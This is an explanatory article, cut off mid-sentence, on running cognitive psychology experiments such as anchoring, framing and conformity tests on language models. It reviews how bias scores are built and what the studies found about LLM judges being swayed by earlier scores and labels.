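# Cognitive psychology experiments on language models, and what human judgment biases reveal about AI judges

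## Human judgment biases and language models as judges

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift of judgment away from a stated standard, caused by something irrelevant under that standard. Psychologists have documented such biases in people for decades, often by asking two groups the same question with one incidental detail changed. Researchers now run the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly to learn how closely the models resemble the people whose writing they were trained on, and partly because many organisations use language models to grade other models' answers, and a grader influenced by irrelevant details gives wrong grades.

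### What makes a judgment biased

The definition needs a normative standard, which is a rule that determines the unbiased answer. In much of psychology, the correct answer is not in dispute, as when participants are asked whether a word was on a list they read. *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, an article on how psychologists assess human reasoning, contrasts this with research on decision making, where experimenters need a normative theory before they can call an answer an error. These theories come from fields outside psychology, such as economics and mathematics. One such standard is logical validity. Another is consistency, which requires the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. Someone who rejects the standard can also reject the finding of bias.

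The definition also requires a factor that is irrelevant under the standard, which is hard to ensure. An earlier examiner's mark, for example, often gives the next examiner accurate information about the essay. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) note in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. In their experiment on models, they drew the "earlier score" at random, so it held no information about the answer under review. But the models had no means of detecting this, so it is debatable whether giving the score some weight was a mistake.

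Finally, the shift has to be systematic, meaning that the factor pushes judgments in a predictable direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) illustrate this with eyesight in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, so they tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. This rule of thumb, which psychologists call a heuristic, takes little effort and usually works, but its errors are predictable from how clear the air is.

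Random error, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. Suppose two raters each mark eight copies of one essay without realising it is the same essay each time. The marking scheme, properly applied, gives the essay 6 out of 10. Four of the copies carry the name of a famous school, though the scheme does not mention schools.

| Rater | Marks on plain copies | Marks on copies with the school's name | Shift in the average |
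|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 4, 8, 5, 7 (average 6) | 7, 4, 8, 5 (average 6) | 0 |
| Biased | 6, 6, 6, 6 (average 6) | 7, 7, 7, 7 (average 7) | +1 |

The noisy rater does worse on any single essay, missing by 1.5 points on average, while the biased rater never misses by more than 1. But averaging corrects the noisy rater's marks and not the biased rater's. Having the biased rater mark a hundred more copies with the school's name on them would only make the wrong 7 look more certain. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a related point about rifle teams in a book extract on Maria Shriver's website, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. If a team's shots land together but off the target, an observer suspects a cause, perhaps a bent gunsight, but if they scatter around the bull's-eye, the observer can say little more than that the team shoots badly.

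"Bias" has other meanings in writing about AI, which causes some confusion. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* distinguishes cognitive bias from distortions in a dataset or an algorithm, and from discrimination, meaning patterns that put people or groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Each can contribute to the others. A model that gives essays higher marks because they carry a famous school's name has a cognitive bias in the sense above. It may also discriminate, but showing that requires different evidence.

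### The experiments on people

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward a number or label seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product equal to 40,320. Those who saw it as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw it in ascending order gave 512.

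A framing effect is a difference between judgments of logically equivalent descriptions or questions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of 152 respondents when it was described as "200 people will be saved", but by 22% of 155 when it was described as "400 people will die". The experiment tested whether preferences stayed the same under both wordings, not which programme was better. Different people answered the two versions, so the inconsistency was between groups rather than within any one person's answers.

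Conformity is a change of judgment toward the stated answers of a group. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) seated one unsuspecting student at a time among confederates and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. He instructed the confederates to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 students erred on 36.8% of those trials, while people who judged the lines without a group erred less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never erred.

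Accounts of Asch's conformity experiments usually leave out how often the students resisted the majority. Most answers were correct even under pressure, and only six of the 123 students answered wrongly on all twelve trials, so about 95% defied the majority at least once. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 14 gave the percentage of answers that followed the majority, while one gave the larger percentage that didn't. Sixteen mentioned the students who conformed at least once, and none mentioned the 95%. "People conform" is a poor standard for comparing models with people, because a model that followed a wrong majority on every trial would be doing something very few of Asch's students did.

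Stanley Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, studied authority in a harsher setting. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat told each of 40 men to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six men continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and 14 refused at some point. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the procedure predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach the maximum.

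Milgram's study is the standard reference for the power of authority, but it fits the definition of bias less neatly than the others. He measured whether people carried out an order, which they often did while sweating and trembling. Authority affects judgment when someone reaches a different conclusion because of who is said to hold a view, such as giving an essay a higher mark because a professor praised it. A person might obey an order they think is wrong, or accept an expert's opinion without being ordered to. The obedience figures are therefore not a direct baseline for how often a model defers to a famous name.

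In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) studied the effect of prior belief by giving students syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). They varied validity and believability independently, so some valid arguments had unbelievable conclusions and some invalid ones had believable conclusions.

### What an LLM judge does

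An LLM judge is a large language model that scores answers, or chooses between them, in place of a human rater. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) attribute the appeal of LLM judges to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference answer, often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human raters notice these qualities but take time and money.

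A language model judge receives a prompt containing the task, the answer under review and the criteria, and replies with a verdict. It commonly scores a single answer against a rubric, a written description of what each mark means. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a rubric that runs from 0 to 5, with marks below 1 for unacceptable work and 5 for excellent work, and an answer needs at least 4 to pass. A judge may instead see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or rank a longer list. It may also attach a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Many judges write an explanation along with the verdict. A judge's verdicts can be inconsistent across formats. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, and then fail to prefer the first when it compares them directly.

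Their formal definition of the judge's task has four inputs: the kind of evaluation, the criteria, the item under review and, optionally, a reference answer. This list can also serve as a normative standard. If a prompt also contains a previous score, the author's name or other judges' votes, and the criteria give these no role, the verdict should be the same as without them. This standard is convenient because it doesn't require agreement on what score an answer deserves, but it is limited for the same reason, since a judge that gave every answer a 3 would meet it.

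Researchers use LLM judges in benchmarks, the shared sets of tasks on which they compare models. MT-Bench and G-Eval, two well-known evaluation schemes, both work this way. Companies use LLM judges in content filters, where the verdict determines whether text gets through. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that in automatic revision loops, the verdict determines whether a draft is accepted or revised again, and the score from one round can remain in the prompt for the next.

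Developers also use verdicts as rewards for training other models, which can pass a judge's bias on to those models. The model in training produces answers, the judge scores or compares them, and the training procedure makes answers like those the judge favored more likely. Random errors in the verdicts tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for answers that mention an expert, for example, would not. The new model could then learn to mention experts even when they are irrelevant to the question.

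### How a model is trained, and why it might share human biases

Most LLM judges are ordinary chat models with grading instructions, so their tendencies come from ordinary training. Developers first train a model on a large collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment, gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular disposition to help anyone. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

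Instruction tuning trains a model further on example instructions paired with suitable answers, so that it carries out requests. Preference training usually comes next. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, human or model raters choose the better ones, and training shifts the model toward the kind they chose. Developers often first train a second model to imitate the raters' choices, because it can supply rewards for far more answers than people could rate. Current models usually go through other stages too, such as practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

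Researchers had reason to expect human biases from two of these stages. The first stage uses mostly human writing, including estimates, verdicts and arguments by people prone to anchoring and deference, and a model that predicts such writing well might reproduce those biases. Li and colleagues suggest that judges may inherit implicit biases from their training text. Preference training adds human ratings. If raters give higher scores to answers that agree with them or sound authoritative, the model learns to produce such answers and may also come to favour them when it judges.

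The expectation is reasonable but could be wrong. Human writing also includes logic textbooks and a large literature on how to avoid these errors, and a model might draw on that instead. Psychologists' explanations for the human results also do not easily apply to models. Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to people starting from a number and adjusting too little. Asch's students had to contradict their peers aloud, some of whom were their friends. A language model does not face peers in this way, so if its answer moves toward a majority, the cause is probably different. A model's training data may also include many descriptions of the disease problem, in which case a human-looking answer could be reproduced from the published result.

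Several questions remain for experiments to answer. Do irrelevant numbers, wordings, names, majorities and beliefs change language models' verdicts, and do they change them as much as they change the verdicts of people who see the same material? If so, does instruction tuning strengthen the effect, or was it already present in the base model? How much of a human-like answer comes from recognising a famous experiment? Anyone who uses an LLM judge will also want to know whether a bias score from a psychology test predicts how the model will grade real answers, and whether remedies that help people, such as a warning or an instruction to consider the opposite, also help models. And if a model and a person make the same error, what can researchers infer about why the model made it?

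## How a human experiment becomes a test for a model

Researchers adapt a psychology experiment for a language model by rewriting the experiment as pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) does this for 30 biases. Its anchoring test shows each step.

### From an experiment to a pair of prompts

The first step is to choose a paradigm, an established procedure for producing the bias in people. Malberg and colleagues used the one from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. They wrote a control template and a treatment template, with gaps for the details. In both, a manager allocates a resource by choosing one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. In the treatment template, the manager must first answer whether they intend to allocate more than some percentage, the anchor. The templates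 are otherwise identical, so if the answers consistently differ, the added question is the cause.

Next, the researchers filled the gaps many times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote details for 200 management scenarios, such as a marketing manager budgeting for a promotion on social media. A program supplied the anchor, which was 87 in the marketing example. Both versions of a test used the same details. The researchers told GPT-4o not to include numbers, since a stray figure could act as a second anchor.

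Earlier work shows why one prompt per bias is too few. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave chatbots a handful of fixed prompts in March 2023 and again in August. In March, Google's Bard chose different programmes under the two wordings of the disease problem, but in August it chose consistently. ChatGPT-3.5 solved a problem about a mammogram result in March but got it wrong in August. With so few prompts, nobody can tell whether the models had changed or the answers varied by chance.

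Researchers also have to vary the order of the options, because models often favour an option because of its position. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests. They sent the two versions to the model separately, so that its answer to one could not affect its answer to the other. They let the model reason freely before choosing, then asked it in a second request to extract the chosen option from its reply.

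### The bias score

The bias score compares how often the model chooses the target option, the one the bias would favour, in the two versions:

$$\text{bias score} = P(\text{target} \mid \text{treatment}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{control})$$

Suppose an LLM judge chooses between answers A and B, and the treatment prompt adds that most earlier raters preferred B. If the judge picks B 90% of the time under treatment and 70% under control, the score is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, or 20 percentage points. A negative score would mean the judge moved away from the majority. The 90% alone would be misleading because the judge usually picks B even without that information, perhaps because B is better.

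The control share also limits the score. If the judge already picked B 95% of the time, the majority could add at most 5 percentage points. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge had this problem in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that was almost certain of many answers. They made the tasks harder by putting spaces between the letters of words.

When the answers are ratings, researchers can subtract one average rating from the other instead. Malberg and colleagues usually divided the difference between the two ratings by the larger one, so their scores are not percentage points. On a seven-point scale, a two-point shift from 2 to 4 scores 0.50, while the same shift from 4 to 6 scores 0.33.

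### Repeated samples are not participants

When a researcher asks a model the same question a hundred times, all the answers come from one trained network, whereas a hundred human participants are different people. For this reason, Shaki and colleagues treated GPT-3 as a single participant and varied the format of their questions to get more data. The independent unit is the item, meaning one scenario in both its versions. If the claim is about language models in general, the unit is the model.

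Counting each sample as a separate participant makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose a researcher has 20 items, samples a model 100 times on each version of each item, and gets the same answer all 100 times for any one prompt. The model picks the target on 14 items in the control condition, and on those 14 plus four more in the treatment condition, so the shares are 70% and 90%.

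| What the researcher counts as independent | Bias score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 answers per version | +20 points | 1.2 points | 17.6 to 22.4 points |
| 20 items | +20 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 to 39.2 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Here the other 99 samples per prompt added no information, and the result depends on four items where the answer flipped. With so few flips, even the second interval is too narrow. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

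Repeated answers to the same item usually vary somewhat, so they provide more information than identical answers would. For 20 items answered 100 times each, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent answers is 2,000 / (1 + 99ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. This gives about 183 when ρ is 0.1 and 20 when ρ is 1.

Published analyses can have this problem too. In one experiment, Shaki and colleagues analysed 79 words, each in six formats and two conditions, for a total of 948 queries. Their statistical test had 946 degrees of freedom, which means they treated the queries as independent, although the formats differed only in details such as "Q" or "Question" and the punctuation that followed. GPT-3's confidence rose from 56% to 76%, an effect large enough that it would probably survive a correction, but a rise from 81% to 85% in another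 of their experiments might not.

Models are not fully independent of each other. Malberg and colleagues found similar biases in some models from the same family, such as Google's Gemma models, so twenty models may provide less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

### Base models, refusals and unreadable answers

Base models only continue text, so researchers score them by how likely they make each answer. The researchers supply the prompt up to the point where the answer would begin, record the probability of each option, and divide the target option's probability by the total for all the options. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the share for "yes" is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

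Psychologists cannot measure such probabilities in people. Shaki and colleagues used them with GPT-3 in place of reaction times, which indicate how hard a task is for a person but depend on prompt length in a model. But a longer option tends to have a lower probability simply because it contains more words, and a chat model that reasons before answering may reach a different answer from the one its first-word probabilities favour. Researchers comparing a base model with its tuned version need to score both the same way. Otherwise, the scoring method may cause any difference they find.

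Refusals and unreadable answers can also distort the score. Suppose the treatment prompt adds a doctor's endorsement of the target option. If the model never refused, it would choose the target 70 times in 100 with or without the endorsement. Under treatment, however, it refuses 20 times, always where it would otherwise have contradicted the doctor. If the researcher drops the refusals, the target's share rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and the bias score is +17.5 points, although the model never switched to the doctor's view. The endorsement may have caused the refusals, but they don't show that the model agreed with the doctor. The researcher can find a range for the score by counting all the missing answers first against the target and then for it. Here the range is 0 to +20 points.

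### The first experiments on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model 12 classic problems. It answered six correctly, and all 12 answers were human-like. This standard was easy to meet because it included both correct answers and common human mistakes. Small changes to the prompts led to stranger errors. In a task about which cards to turn over to test a rule, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the prompt listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7, but chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A and K.

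Because the famous problems might have been in GPT-3's training data, Binz and Schulz also gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles. It did better than chance but worse than people. They then repeated Kahneman and Tversky's analysis of paired gambles and found three of the six human biases. GPT-3's preferences changed between gains and losses, it favoured guaranteed outcomes, and it gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities.

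Shaki and colleagues tested GPT-3 for five human effects and found four. GPT-3 recognised a word more confidently after a related word, and compared sizes more confidently when the sizes differed more. It associated small numbers with "left" and large ones with "right". It compared animals more confidently when the larger animal's name was in capitals.

The missing effect was anchoring. Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 to estimate the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols after it had seen a small or a large number. They chose this task because GPT-3 already knew the answers to the usual anchoring questions. In the first version, its average estimates were 41.5 and 41.3, and in two of the other three versions the large number clearly lowered the estimate. But the task was to complete a line of code, which is very different from estimating a percentage in conversation, so the result is weak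 evidence that GPT-3 was immune to anchors in general.

### Two large batteries

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models released in 2024 for 30 biases. They built five tests for each bias in each of 200 scenarios, 30,000 in total. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models, and most average scores were in the same direction as the human bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for the bandwagon effect, a preference for the majority's opinion. Scores varied widely between models. On the bandwagon effect, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 and Mistral Small scored 0.01.

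On average, the models strongly reversed two human biases. People tend to favour the current state of affairs, and they tend to sell investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled in each one 25 ways, and wrote each version at five levels of detail. This produced 27,500 prompts and, with some models tested at several randomness settings, 2,887,500 responses. The share of answers that matched the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character when the situation may be responsible.

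Each bias in this battery has only 20 to 40 templates, and the 25 ways of filling a template share its structure. Millions of answers can therefore measure the models' behaviour on those templates very precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models would behave on new ones.

Knipper and colleagues' scores also have no control condition. In their framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another has an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. But a model might choose the second surgeon because it cannot do the subtraction, or because it is guessing. This may partly explain why they found less bias in larger models, with most of the reduction below about 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training), while Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between size and bias.

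### A judge that always picks the last option

A control condition creates the opposite problem, because a model can score well without reasoning well. For example, a judge that ignores the question and always picks the last option will score well if the last option is usually correct.

| Position of the target option | Target chosen under control | Target chosen under treatment | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
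| Last in both versions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Last in half the prompts of each version | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Last under control, first under treatment | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| First under control, last under treatment | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

The last two rows show how a useless judge's score changes when the order of the options changes along with the treatment. Randomising the order prevents this on average, though chance can still push the score slightly below zero. If the target comes last in 52 of 100 control prompts and 47 of 100 treatment prompts, the judge scores −5 points.

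Malberg and colleagues included a similar case, a program that chose options at random. Its average score was close to zero on every bias because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But when the sign was ignored, its scores averaged 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models, because its answers changed more between versions than theirs did.

The smallest language model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, also looked unusually unbiased. It scored 0.15 on anchoring and 0.10 on framing, while GPT-4o scored 0.60 and 0.48. But Llama failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. In the set of tests by Knipper and colleagues, where random choices of the biased option count as bias, it had the second-worst average of the 45 models.

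Researchers can detect such models by reporting accuracy on questions with known answers and by checking whether a choice stays the same when the options are reversed. Shaki and colleagues included 100 strings of consonants in their word-recognition test, and GPT-3 judged that they were not words, with an average confidence above 99%. The judge that always picks the last option would fail a question with a known answer whenever the right answer came first.

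## Anchoring: the pull of a number already seen

When the anchor and the answer are both numbers, the size of a shift means little without the distance between the anchors. An estimate that rises by 20 has moved a long way if the anchors were 25 apart, but hardly at all if they were 2,000 apart. The anchoring index takes this into account:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

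In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median estimate was 45% with an anchor of 65 and 25% with an anchor of 10. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, which here is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

An experiment with experienced trial judges produced a similar figure. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that the judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime. Dividing that difference by the 22 months between the demands gives an index of about 0.36. The demand had this effect even though the "prosecutor" was a computer science student.

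Researchers also have to decide how extreme the anchors should be. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had a separate group answer the questions without anchors. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. This made the anchors about equally extreme for every question, so the results could be pooled.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) calculated the index for 11 language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, using 60 questions such as how many fjords Norway has. Each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, then gave an estimate. The average index was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to the paper. But Huang and colleagues dropped the minus signs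 before averaging, so a shift away from the anchor also counted as anchoring. Erratic answers can therefore raise a model's average, which may explain part of the small models' high scores.

### Two explanations of the human effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move toward more plausible values and stop at the first one they find acceptable, which is at the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from 0 °C, where water freezes, and work downward.

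This explanation requires the anchor to be outside the plausible range, since people otherwise have no reason to move away from it. But plausible anchors also affect estimates. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite a study in which price anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900.

They proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people consider whether it might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts consistent with that value. Someone asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the United Nations might think of how large Africa is. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate.

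If this is right, an anchor should have less effect when the facts it brings to mind don't apply to the second question. Strack and Mussweiler tested this by asking 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. For example, a student might say whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor), then estimate its height or width. Estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. If the number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension should not have mattered.

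Mussweiler and Strack also found that people recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster after comparing the average price of a German car with 40,000 marks than after comparing it with 20,000. This fits selective accessibility, because a high price should bring expensive cars to mind. Mussweiler and colleagues still accept that people may adjust from an implausible anchor they supply themselves, as with the vodka.

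The two explanations predict different things about a judge who sees an earlier mark. Suppose any mark from 4 to 5 would be plausible for an essay. Under insufficient adjustment, the judge should stop near 4 whether the earlier mark was 1 or 3. Under selective accessibility, a low mark should bring the essay's faults to mind, and a low spelling mark should affect a new spelling mark more than a new logic mark.

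### An earlier score in the judge's prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an earlier score changes a language model's verdict on the same answer. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote one "competent but not exceptional" answer to each task, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5 under three prompt conditions:

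- The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric.
- The revision prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- The anchored prompt added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, as well as the note about revision.

The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4, to imitate a revision loop. In such a loop, an answer that had passed would not be reviewed again.

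They called each model 100 times for every combination of task and prompt at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 8 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 100 = 192,000 attempted evaluations. Of these, 185,271 gave a usable score. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks rather than the individual answers, so the many calls per text did not make the intervals too narrow.

| Judge | Shift in average score, anchored minus baseline | 95% interval | Change in share of answers passed |
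|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
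| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two only barely do. The shift in score is a poor guide to the effect on decisions. Gemma's average score fell by less than a third as much as DeepSeek-R1's, but its pass rate fell further. A small shift can change many decisions when the scores are close to the pass mark.

The effect also varied by task, averaging −0.05 for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of task. Larger models weren't clearly less susceptible, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama shifted less than the 70-billion-parameter one.

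One possible explanation is that scores near 5 have little room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this using the 60 combinations of model and task with a baseline average from 3.0 to just under 4.5. Fifty of them still shifted downward, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so limited room at the top of the scale cannot be the whole explanation.

It is harder to say which part of the prompt caused the shift. The anchored prompt differed from the revision prompt in both the prior score and the attempt number, and "attempt 4" alone could suggest a weak answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating their effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

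Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment also can't distinguish a pull toward the number from harsher marking of work that has failed before. Prior scores above the baseline would separate the two explanations, because only a pull toward the number would raise the new score.

A judge's prompt can contain other potential anchors. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge used to evaluate a financial advisory assistant. When the researchers added one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt, its scores for unrelated answers shifted.

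### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

An average score can hide changes in how likely a model is to give each possible score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probability GPT-4.1 gave to each digit as it wrote its score. They chose one creative-writing task with a large effect and used prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

Under the baseline prompt, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 had 0.074. Under the anchored prompt, 4 had a probability of almost 1, whichever prior score appeared. The average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full anchored prompt. The added information therefore lowered the scores, but the size of the prior score hardly changed the digit.

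The anchoring index would not detect an effect like this, because it compares scores given after a high anchor with scores given after a low one, not with scores given without an anchor. If a judge deducted the same amount after any prior score, its index would be close to zero.

However, the probe covered only the first digit. GPT-4.1 was also writing decimals, since its scores averaged 4.36 and nearly all of them started with 4. A higher prior score could have moved its score from 4.2 to 4.5 without changing the probability of a first digit of 4.

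Results on a summarisation task look much more like ordinary anchoring, because the size of the prior score clearly did matter. GPT-4.1's average fell from 4.25 at baseline to 3.82 with the anchored prompt, and each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. A straight line with that slope gives a new score of about 3.4 for a prior score of 1.0, and about 4.2, almost the baseline average, for a prior score of 3.9.

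Kapetanovic and colleagues found a weaker version of the digit pattern in Llama 3.2 3B and little or no change in the two larger Llama models. The evidence that only the presence of a score matters therefore comes mostly from one model on one task. That evidence would not rule out insufficient adjustment, which predicts that adjustment stops at a similar point whenever it starts from an anchor below the plausible range.

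### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Labels can act as anchors too. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had misclassified 222 of them, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge those 222 again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the errors (48 cases) when the prompt left out the classifier's wrong label. Telling it that this was a second evaluation made little difference (22.97%). When the prompt also included the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11.26% (25 cases) and chose the same wrong label in 81.53% of cases, up from 65.77%.

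For the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. It switched to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label.

These results matter for systems that use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Here the second model caught about half as many mistakes when its prompt included the first one's answers as when it didn't.

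### What happens inside the model

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where in a model an anchor has its effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Causal tracing temporarily corrupts these activations, then restores them one at a time.

The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the researchers give the model the whole prompt and record its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input for selected words, such as the anchor, "higher" and "lower". In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation for one word at one layer. They then measure how much this repairs the model's answer:

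$$\text{recovery} = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

Here *P* is the set of probabilities for the next word fragment, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A large recovery means the restored activation strongly influences the answer.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had most of their influence before the middle layers, and that influence was usually no greater than that of the question's subject. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it acts mostly on early processing.

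Causal tracing is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers change the activations and observe the result. But a word can lose influence at its own position in later layers because the model has already copied its information elsewhere, so an effect in early layers isn't necessarily superficial. The noise also disrupts all the information about the anchor, including that it is a number. Replacing the activations for a high anchor with those for a low one would test the shift itself more directly.

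Huang and colleagues also traced only ten questions in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, all chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge whose scores didn't clearly shift. The tracing may help explain Llama's estimates, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 or Claude lowered their scores.

Another approach, attribution, measures how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output without examining the model's internal workings. *CBEval* (2024) used an attribution method based on Shapley values, from game theory, and found that an anchor of 750 had the second-largest influence of any word fragment in one prompt.

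Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used attribution and also measured the estimates of six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. He adapted the question about African countries to other groups, such as Asian countries, and used several pairs of anchors 55 points apart. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of collecting written answers.

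This average rose with the higher anchor in 58 of 60 comparisons. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The shift in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 20 points, but that figure comes from a single question.

For the attribution, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. He added the anchor to each combination *S* and averaged the change in the log-probability of an answer, which gives the anchor's Banzhaf value:

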